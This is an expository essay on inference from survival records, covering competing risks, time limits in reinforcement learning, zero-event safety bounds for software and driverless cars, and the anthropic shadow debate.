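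Corrections for censoring usually assume that it is not informative. Kubota, Takahashi and Saito (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring*, studied how to judge a new policy from logs collected under an old one. A robot appears in the log as still running at hour t only if it has not fallen and nobody has stopped it. If falling and being stopped are independent, the share still running is S × G, where S is the probability of not having fallen and G the probability of not having been stopped. Standard methods treat this product as S, so they underestimate survival. If S is 80% and the owner has stopped half the robots at random, only 40% are still running, and dividing by G recovers the 80%. When G is small, each robot still running counts for many, and the estimate becomes unstable. Dividing by G is valid only if, among robots in the same situation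 taking the same action, those stopped were no closer to falling than the rest.

*How real is the random censorship model in medical studies?* (2017) points out that no statistical test can establish that independence. Any reason to believe it must come from how the trial worked, such as an end date fixed in advance.

Now suppose that a supervisor switched off the seven robots because each looked endangered, and that the ten robots still walked 900 hours in total. Falling and being switched off are *competing risks*, since whichever comes first prevents the other. If all seven alarms were false, the robots would fall at a rate of 3/900 per hour without the supervisor. If every alarm came just before a fall, the rate would be 10/900. If k alarms were true, it would be (3 + k)/900, but the log does not contain k. Data from a thousand times as many robots would give precise estimates of the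 rates of falls and alarms, but not of the share of alarms that were true.

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves a general version of this. In its setup, each individual has a potential survival time for every cause of death, which is the age at which that cause would kill it if no other could. Observers see only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. A model in which the causes are independent can reproduce any pattern of such observations exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes really are independent. In one of the paper's examples, the true probability of surviving the first cause alone to age 10 is 37%, but an error-free calculation that assumes independence gives 14%. The assumption exaggerates the danger in that example, but it hides the danger when a supervisor steps in just before a fall.

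How much this matters depends on what the owner wants to know. With constant rates, the ten robots support three different answers to the question of how likely a robot is to fall within 100 hours:

| Situation | Chance of a fall within 100 hours |
|---|---|
| The supervisor stays on duty | 20% |
| The supervisor leaves, and the alarms had nothing to do with danger | 28% |
| The supervisor leaves, and every alarm had prevented a fall | 67% |

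The 20% estimate does not depend on any assumption about the alarms, because it describes the fleet as it actually ran. Analysts who treat the switch-offs as ordinary censoring get 28%, which is wrong for the supervised fleet and possibly far too low for an unsupervised one. Alligon and colleagues report the same confusion in a study of relapse after stem cell transplants. Treating death as censoring gave a five-year relapse probability of 51.5%, compared with 31.6% when the analysis accounted for dead patients being unable to relapse.

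Additional measurements can help, but they require further assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two standard families of models that include explanatory variables, such as a robot's weight or the state of the path. The supervisor could also leave running a random sample of the robots that look endangered, which would reveal how many alarms were true but might destroy some robots.

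### Time limits and crashes in reinforcement learning

A training run in reinforcement learning can also end in two ways. A robot may crash, which is an event, or reach a time limit, which is a form of censoring because the robot would have carried on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) found in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that learners commonly treated the two alike. After a crash, the learner's update target leaves out the value of the next state. Leaving it out at a time limit as well is a mistake, because it treats the robot as if it had crashed.

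Suppose each of the ten robots earns 1 point per hour, with γ = 0.99. The value v of walking the path then satisfies v = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − p) × v. With p = 3/900, v is about 75. A learner that treats the seven stops as crashes uses p = 10/900 and gets about 48. Pardo and colleagues point out that the false hazard also depends on the agent's behaviour. If an agent stands in one safe place for an episode of T steps, that state appears to end the episode with probability 1/T, but if the agent always walks away, the apparent probability is zero. Stored experience therefore goes out of date as the policy changes.

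Their remedy is to keep the next state's value in the target whenever a time limit ends an episode. With this change, an agent trained on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later found significant improvements from the same change on other simulated robots. The opposite mistake is to keep that value after a crash, which makes the estimate include rewards the agent can no longer earn.

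When the time limit really is the end of the task, Pardo and colleagues let the agent see how much time remains, and it learns that a disaster at the last moment brings no later penalty. In their smallest example, the agent earns 1 point for jumping into a trap and loses 1 point for every step it spends there, so the best policy is to wait and jump on the final step. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, in what they call a "photo finish". That is correct for a 300-step task but would be disastrous for a robot that had to keep going.

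Part of the confusion came from software. Older versions of Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. Version 0.26 replaced it with "terminated" and "truncated". Here "truncated" refers to a time limit and is unrelated to left truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows that the factor (1 − done) in the learner's target becomes (1 − terminated).

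Some recent methods use the censored likelihood directly. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot to reach goals by estimating the "hazard" of arriving at each step. Runs that reach the goal count as events, and runs that hit the time limit count as censored. The limit is fixed in advance, so this censoring is non-informative. A crash is different because a wrecked robot will never arrive. The paper notes that crashes call for a competing-risks model, which it leaves to future work. The method also did not account for what happened after arrival. A follow-up, *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated humanoid that lunges at its target and falls on reaching it, and changes the event to staying at the goal for several consecutive steps.

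### How a learner comes to favour short, failing runs

In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trace similar falls to a missing factor in *contrastive* reinforcement learning, which teaches a robot to reach many goals without a separate reward for each. The learner picks a moment in a recorded run and a later moment h steps on, drawing h with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). It treats where the robot was at the later moment as a goal that the earlier action led to. A network called the critic learns to score these pairs of action and goal above mismatched ones, and a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions with high scores.

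If the robot has only L more valid steps before it fails, draws beyond L have no place to refer to. The total probability of the remaining draws is

(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−1)) = 1 − γ^L

Li and colleagues call this the *survival mass*. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.096 for L = 10 and 0.993 for L = 500. Standard contrastive learning rescales both to 1, so a run ten steps from disaster gets about 10.5 times the weight it should, while the weight of the long run barely changes. The same rescaling turned AIXI's risky environment into its safe counterpart.

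Early in training, most runs are short and end in failure, so the learner may keep reinforcing the behaviour that led to failure. Later, it may learn to reach a goal so fast that it cannot avoid falling.

Li and colleagues make two corrections. The first multiplies each training example's contribution to the critic's loss by the survival mass of its run, which cancels the rescaling. The critic's scores still describe only where the robot goes if it survives, so the second correction restores the chance of surviving. A small extra network estimates the survival mass Z for each state and action, and the actor adds log Z to the critic's score. The coefficient on log Z is exactly 1 because the true value is Z times the rescaled value. A survival mass of 0.096 lowers the score by about 2.3. An absorbing "failure" state would also have preserved the missing probability, but Li and colleagues rejected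 it because nobody would set failure as a goal for the robot.

They compared the corrected method with the original on twelve simulated tasks, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The robots included four-legged "ants" and humanoids. These are five of the tasks, with averages over five training runs:

| Task | Steps at the goal, original → corrected | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
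|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Average survival time and time at the goal rose in all twelve tasks, though time at the goal barely changed in some. The share of episodes that reached the goal rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all of them with ants. Li and colleagues reply that time at the goal rose in those five tasks too. That is a good answer if the robot has to stay at its goal, but a weaker one if it only has to deliver something there.

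Nearly all the improvement came from the second correction, adding log Z. On Humanoid Goal, with smaller networks, the original method averaged 14 steps at the goal. Reweighting the critic alone raised this to 28, adding log Z alone raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297. The tenfold overweighting of short runs was therefore much less damaging than the actor's failure to account for survival.

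The experimenters made falls more common by reducing ground friction and weakening the humanoid's joints, so the gains may be smaller for steadier robots. The method also needs a simulator that records each failure and provides a new robot.

### Time limits in the survival mass

To train the network that estimates Z, Li and colleagues draw a step count and label the example "survived" if the robot had not failed by then. They also label it "survived" if the count exceeds the time limit, which they acknowledge can overestimate the survival mass.

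The ten robots show how large the error can be. With time measured in hours from the start and γ = 0.99, the three destroyed robots have survival masses of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.63. If the other seven are counted as surviving every draw, each has a mass of 1 and the average for all ten is 0.84. If their futures ended at hour 100, each would have a mass of 0.63 and the average would be 0.58. A constant hazard of 3/900 implies 0.75.

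Li and colleagues' algorithm uses both conventions. When weighting the critic's examples, it counts only recorded steps, so a robot ten steps from the time limit gets the same weight, 0.096, as one ten steps from a fall. This weighting still cancels the rescaling exactly because the rescaling used the same recorded steps, but the estimate of Z has no such cancellation.

The resulting error was probably small in Li and colleagues' experiments. Only about 1 draw in 25,000 passes the limit with 1,000 steps left, but the share rises to 37% with 100 steps left and 90% with ten. Over a full episode without a failure, about a tenth of the labels depend on unobserved steps. The share would be much larger with shorter episodes or a discount factor closer to 1. Li and colleagues suggest the censored likelihood from *SVL* as a future correction, which would stop the learner from counting unobserved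 steps as safe. But if a motor starts to overheat only after step 1,000, no run in the training data contains the failure, and any estimate for those later steps must rely on an assumption about how the hazard continues.

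## What can be inferred when the event has never happened

If none of the owner's robots has fallen, dividing falls by hours walked gives an estimated hazard of zero, whether the robots have walked for ten hours or ten thousand. The longer record is better evidence of safety. Statisticians express the difference with an upper bound, the largest hazard at which a record with no falls would still be reasonably likely.

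### The rule of three

Suppose a robot crosses a ledge n times without falling, and each crossing carries the same hazard p, independently of the rest. The probability of this record is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a 95% upper bound excludes every hazard that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the bound is about 0.003, or one fall in 333 crossings (0.00299 without the approximation). If the owner's robots had walked 700 hours with no falls and no missing records, the bound would have been 3/700, or about 0.0043 falls per hour.

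Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), crediting it to Hanley. With small samples, it rules out only high rates. For example, a surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

The 95% means that a hazard above 0.003 would produce an event-free record this long at most 5% of the time. Concluding that the hazard has a 95% probability of being below 0.003 would require a prior.

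### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior treats every hazard p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Multiplying it by the likelihood of n safe crossings, (1 − p)^n, and rescaling gives the posterior density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, whose mean is 1/(n + 2). The chance of surviving m more crossings is the average of (1 − p)^m over this posterior, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For n = m = 1,000 that is 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. Under this prior, a robot that has survived many crossings always has about an even chance of surviving as many again.

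The *Jeffreys prior*, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight on hazards near 0 and 1. Its posterior mean is 1/(2n + 2), about half as large. A third observer might give a 50% probability to the ledge being perfectly safe and spread the rest uniformly. After 1,000 clean crossings, the three priors give these results:

| Prior | Mean hazard | 95% upper bound | Chance of surviving 1,000 more |
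|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 71% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0.000001 | 0 | 99.95% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the mean hazard varies by a factor of a thousand. A few falls would remove most of the disagreement. After three falls in 1,000 crossings, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.0040 and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.0035. The third observer can no longer believe the ledge is perfectly safe, and so agrees with the first.

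*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as if it were the hazard, to avoid choosing a prior, can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the robot has crossed ledge A 300 times without a fall, and long records from other robots put the hazard on ledge B at 0.8%. The upper bound for A is 1%, so a robot that compares ledges by their bounds chooses B. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean hazard on A is 0.33%, so choosing B out of caution more than doubles the expected risk. The paper instead recommends being "candid", which means putting all the available information into the prior and keeping the whole posterior.

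These formulas suit an owner who would be there to record a fall, but it is disputed whether a robot may apply them to its own survival.

### Why testing cannot show extreme safety

Some safety requirements are far too strict for any test to verify. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a civil airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This requirement is reasonable because, even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

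An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. This is the continuous-time version of the uniform-prior result, and it also gives a 50% chance of lasting as long again. For an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the program would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one computer.

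Strong prior beliefs shorten the test only by replacing evidence it would have provided. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer whose prior median time to failure is b hours has a posterior median of b + t₀ after t₀ hours of testing without failure. To reach a median of a million hours with 1,000 hours of testing, the observer must start with a prior median of 999,000 hours.

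The developer's track record is weak evidence for that belief. If all n of a developer's earlier projects met the requirement, then under a uniform prior the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Debugging doesn't justify the belief either. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Few tests would trigger such a fault, but a program with thousands of these faults could still fail often.

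*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) defends its two authors' earlier argument but denies that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but a billion failure-free hours in a simulator bound the hazard only in that simulator. The remaining doubt was increasingly about whether the test set-up was realistic and whether the software that marked the results was correct.

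In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same bound to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 / 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

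Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since come close to the target of 275 million miles. By its own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier, so at that pace the cars would have passed 275 million in July.

The calculation still requires a record with no deaths, and it isn't always clear which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a crash in Dallas that August. Police said a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, which is a reason to count this one. But that rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts once against the mileage of both cars. Counting every death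 that involves a Waymo against Waymo's miles alone would therefore exaggerate its rate by comparison. If one death counts, the 95% bound requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

Even 275 million miles without a death would only support the claim that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. Showing that they are ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about 12 more years at Waymo's recent pace. Less severe crashes are common enough to count directly. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, but this comparison doesn't show how well such crashes predict deaths.

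### The least favourable prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses prior knowledge without requiring a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume that an assessor can defend only one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the hazard is no higher than ε", where ε is the developer's target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the claim under test, here that the hazard is no higher than p.

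For a clean record, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly ε, the highest hazard the statement allows. The other 10% goes just above p, where the claim is false but the hazard is as hard as possible to detect. Writing θ for the prior confidence, the assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean miles is at least

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

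Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at one hundredth of that rate. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ, as the middle column shows. The last column applies their formula to 271.3 million miles, assuming that no death counted.

| Prior confidence in the target | Miles needed | Confidence after 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 99.4% |
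| 10% | 476 million | 67% |

Even with the least favourable prior, the assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs only a quarter of the miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. That confidence has to come from evidence other than driving, such as checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor's initial statement always allows the hazard to be exactly ε.

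A prior that is pessimistic for one question may be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that if the worst-case prior for a bound on the hazard is reused to calculate, say, the average hazard, the result is unjustifiably optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore derive the worst case for a different quantity, the chance that a program handles a given number of future tasks without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without failure support a 99% chance of handling 46 more. They also tried keeping only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of hazard, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and letting the prior take the shape within each range that was worst for the claim. The same claim then required 46,861 tests without failure, which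 means the smooth shape of the uniform prior had supplied roughly nine-tenths of the apparent evidence in the shorter test.

Engineers can also create a clean record by restarting the count. If a program fails on its tenth test, they may repair it, start again, and finish after 4,612 tests in all. Salako and Muhammad describe an earlier argument that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With the same uniform prior, the program would then need 9,229 tests.

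Attempts to use records that lack detail cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which considers a car's safety monitor whose log shows that the monitor made an error, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

Regulators can approve some systems in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 series had flown over 62 million times, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights. Regulators can require confidence in only the first six months of operation with a small fleet, then use that experience to approve the next six months with a larger one.

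Under the uniform prior, however, small steps don't reduce the total risk. After 1,000 flights without a failure, the chance of 50 more is 95%. The chances of successive steps multiply, so the chance of getting from 1,000 flights to 62 million without a failure is about 1 in 62,000, however finely the regulator divides them. The paper's argument works because it also uses a prior probability, based on how the software was built and checked, that the software has no faults at all. The chance of survival can't fall below that probability, as in the third row of the earlier table of priors. Without it, small steps only let the regulator stop after an early failure, which is valuable if people can survive the failure and learn from it.

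### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Suppose the robot made its 1,000 crossings on ten days, 100 on each, and the ledge gives way only in frost. The robot has then completed only ten trials of this danger, and the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a deadly frost is 26%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and its companion *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may be correlated. Salako and Muhammad (2025) review work of this kind and report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

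Conditions also change during testing, as companies update their cars' software and send the cars to new cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles in four cities. Waymo's cars had fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin.

Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for 95% confidence in its safety there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million miles in the second city, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. An extremely long clean record in the first city can increase the testing needed in the second. Such a record is evidence that the first city is exceptionally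 safe for the car, and under the least favourable prior, the second city is more dangerous if that is true.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car tested in winter and then used in summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones.

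An agent's choices can change the conditions under which a bound holds. Suppose the robot has taken 1,000 steps without a fall, 990 of them inland and ten at the cliff edge. The bound of 0.3% applies to that mixture, while the ten edge steps alone give a bound of 26%. If the robot treats its record as a reason to walk along the edge, it relies on a bound that no longer applies, because most of its steps will now be at the edge. An agent that learns from success is likely to make this mistake, because it tends to do more of whatever has worked.

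The bound also assumes a constant hazard. When the hazard varies, a record without the event limits only the sum of the hazards over all trials, to about 3. The limit this places on the current hazard depends on how the hazard has grown. For example, a learning robot might walk faster as its skill improves, making each crossing more dangerous than the last.

| How the hazard changes | Bound on the present hazard after 1,000 clean trials | After 1,000,000 |
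|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
| Grows in proportion to the number of trials | 0.006 | 0.000006 |
| Doubles every 100 trials | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Zero until the robot reaches a critical speed, which it has just reached | None | None |

Steady growth in the hazard only doubles the bound. If the hazard doubles repeatedly, the early trials were so safe that surviving them provides almost no evidence about the current hazard, and the bound stops falling after a few hundred trials. If the hazard is at that bound, the next 100 crossings are as dangerous as all the previous ones together, and the robot has a 5% chance of surviving them. In the last row, the robot has no relevant experience.

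Scale can have a similar effect. After 1,000 clean robot-hours, a bound of 0.003 falls per robot-hour still allows three falls an hour in a fleet of 1,000 robots. The per-robot bound itself fails if robots knock each other off the path. Suppose the clean record came from ten robots walking together for 100 hours. Each robot had nine others to collide with, but would have 999 in a fleet of 1,000 on the same path. If the hazard is proportional to that number, the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.33 per robot-hour. The owner can make this correction only by already knowing that collisions cause falls, because the cause can't be learned from a record without any falls.

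## Whether survivors underestimate the dangers they survived

After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the robot's owner can estimate that the risk of a fall is below about 0.3% per crossing. The robot has the same record, but it could never have observed a different one, because a fall would have destroyed it. Some researchers think survivors who trust such records underestimate the danger. Others think the robot should draw exactly the same conclusion as its owner.

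Most of this dispute concerns natural disasters on Earth. Geologists estimate the frequency of large eruptions and asteroid impacts from layers of ash and old craters, but if an eruption had wiped out the human lineage, no geologist would exist to find its traces. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of possible past catastrophes that no present observer could find in the record.

### The argument for a hidden danger

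Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that historical records understate the frequency of events that could have killed all observers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some catastrophes, had they happened in the past, would have left no observers today.
2. Anyone who examines the record therefore lives in a history without a fatal catastrophe.
3. Such histories contain fewer catastrophes on average than histories in general, because every catastrophe was another chance of extinction.
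4. Scientists estimate future risks from the frequency of past events in the record.

They conclude that these estimates are too low and need an upward correction.

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which on one disputed theory reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Suppose the chance of such an eruption in a given million years is P = 0.5, and the chance that humanity survives it is Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 then have no eruption and keep all their observers. The other 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on only 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general, this share is

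PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true chance P by this share gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q = 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5

Ćirković (2007) had already published the same calculation in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. The factor rises as eruptions become deadlier, reaching 50.5 at Q = 0.01 and growing without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, Ćirković and colleagues therefore recommend "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

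They expect the bias wherever scientists estimate an uncertain and possibly fatal hazard mainly from Earth's own past. Their examples include asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a black hole from what they know of the Sun's neighbourhood, without relying on Earth's survival.

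They also criticised Hut and Rees's argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years. One feared accident is *vacuum decay*, in which empty space collapses into a different state that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody could survive to record it, so they argued that the Earth's long survival is no reason to feel reassured.

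### Two attempts to avoid the bias

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence free of this bias. They found it easily for most cosmic disasters. For example, no other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay is the exception, because nobody could see it destroy another place before it reached them.

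For vacuum decay, they used the date of Earth's formation. Suppose the decay reaches any given region at a constant rate, once per τ years on average, so the region survives for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. If two planets formed 3 billion years apart, the older is about 20 times as likely as the younger to last until observers evolve on it when τ is 1 billion years, but only 1.35 times as likely when τ is 10 billion years. The time observers need to evolve doesn't affect these ratios, because it reduces both planets' chances by the same factor.

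Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a simulation-based estimate of when habitable planets formed. Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late, and if it were below 1.1 billion, fewer than 0.1% would. They concluded that such catastrophes sterilise a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. An earlier safety report had estimated that natural collisions would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, so the annual risk from an accelerator is below 1 in a trillion.

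Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes would end the species at a constant rate μ per year, its probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). With a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, the probability of lasting 200,000 years is 10%. With 1 in 14,000, it is about one in a million. They therefore consider the true rate likely to be below the first figure and almost certain to be below the second. (The rule of three, which uses 5%, would give 1 in 67,000.)

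Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether observer selection had distorted these bounds. Perhaps a species needs a very long time to develop the language, writing and science needed to study its past. Every species that got that far would then find a long history behind it, however dangerous its world. They note that this problem doesn't depend on consciousness. A machine would have it too if its ability to make an estimate were correlated with the quantity it was estimating, as it is for the robot on the ledge.

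They built four models of how long observers take to appear, and used each to calculate the likelihood of different extinction rates, given that the species had survived long enough to produce observers. In the simplest model, observers appear through a single chance step with a constant probability per year. Even if that step takes billions of years on average, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

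The correction is small because dangerous worlds produce observers either early or not at all. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years, and becoming observers typically takes a million. The rare species that succeed will have done so within about 1,000 years, so their history will be short. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. The same is true in two other models, one where the step to observers becomes more probable over time and one where it takes several steps in a row, unless their settings make early observers almost impossible.

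In the fourth model, observers appear after a fixed time. If that time is 200,000 years, every species with observers has a history at least that long, so under this method that history is no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the model as implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, they put the chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million (e^−20 is closer to 1 in 485 million). Anyone who takes such luck seriously should also allow some small chance that observers appear early. They add that symbolic art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing does not look fixed.

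The records of other species are consistent with these bounds. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical mammals also have extinction rates below the bounds. This evidence applies only to natural risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so humanity's 200,000 years of survival without nuclear weapons are not evidence about how dangerous those weapons are.

### Why long survival cancels the correction

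Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. In his example, Supervolcano, one person lives on Earth in each generation until life ends. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives after many generations, knows Q but not P. He finds that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations and that none ended life. Thomas argues that Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as he would be if f were the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses.

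The factor of 5.5 does not contradict this, because it compares a given P with the eruption rate that survivors should expect to find. If P is 1/2, they should expect to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11. But survivors who find eruptions in 1 period in 11 should not necessarily conclude that P is 1/2. Where P is 1/11, survivors usually find even fewer eruptions, about 1 in 101 periods. However, far more observers survive in such worlds, so if the two kinds of world are equally common, most observers who find eruptions in 1 period in 11 live where P is 1/11.

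Suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and Q is 0.1. He compares two hypotheses, P = 1/11 and P = 1/2:

| What Jack learns | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no fatal eruption in 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
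| Both facts together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row contains the upward correction, because among survivors a record with a single eruption favours the higher chance. But the first row favours the lower chance much more strongly, because a world with frequent and deadly eruptions would probably have no survivors. The combined odds are 72 to 1, the same odds Jack would get from one head in 11 coin tosses with nobody's life at stake.

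Thomas explains the exact match with a second example, Barking Dog. Jacob tosses a coin repeatedly to estimate its chance of heads. Each time his dog sees heads, it barks with a known probability, but it stays silent throughout. Jacob has counted the heads, and given that count, the chance of silence does not depend on the coin's bias. If he had not watched the coin, the silence would suggest that heads were rare. In the same way, if there were k eruptions, the chance that life survived all of them is Q^k, whatever P is.

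The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same consequence, although Ćirković and colleagues do not draw it. In that model there are N possible disasters. Each happens with probability α and, if it happens, kills everyone with probability β. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The part that contains α is the ordinary formula for k heads in N tosses. With uniform priors, observers who find two disasters out of four possible ones should put the mean of α at 1/2, as they would for a coin that landed heads twice in four tosses. Their survival changes only their estimate of β, whose mean falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If they find no disasters, the last factor equals 1, so they learn that disasters are probably rare but nothing about whether they would survive one.

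The hardest case is Q = 0, where every eruption is fatal, so Jack knows without looking that there have been none. Thomas holds that Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero, just as he would be confident that a coin's chance of heads is close to zero after 1,000 tails in a row. An estimate of exactly zero would be too low in both cases, but the same problem arises whenever someone estimates a rate from zero events.

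### The fishing net and the Martian

An analogy gives the belief in a shadow much of its appeal. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about smaller fish, because she could not have caught any. Likewise, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his record, so the record seems to be no evidence about fatal eruptions.

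Thomas points out that Sarah has two pieces of evidence, the size of the holes in her net and the size of the fish she caught. Once she knows the size of the holes, the size of the fish adds no evidence about the pond. In the usual version of the story, the size of the holes is also unrelated to what lives there. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are strong evidence that it has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Jack's counterpart to the holes is that he lives after so many generations, which is evidence about eruptions because frequent fatal ones would probably have ended the sequence before him.

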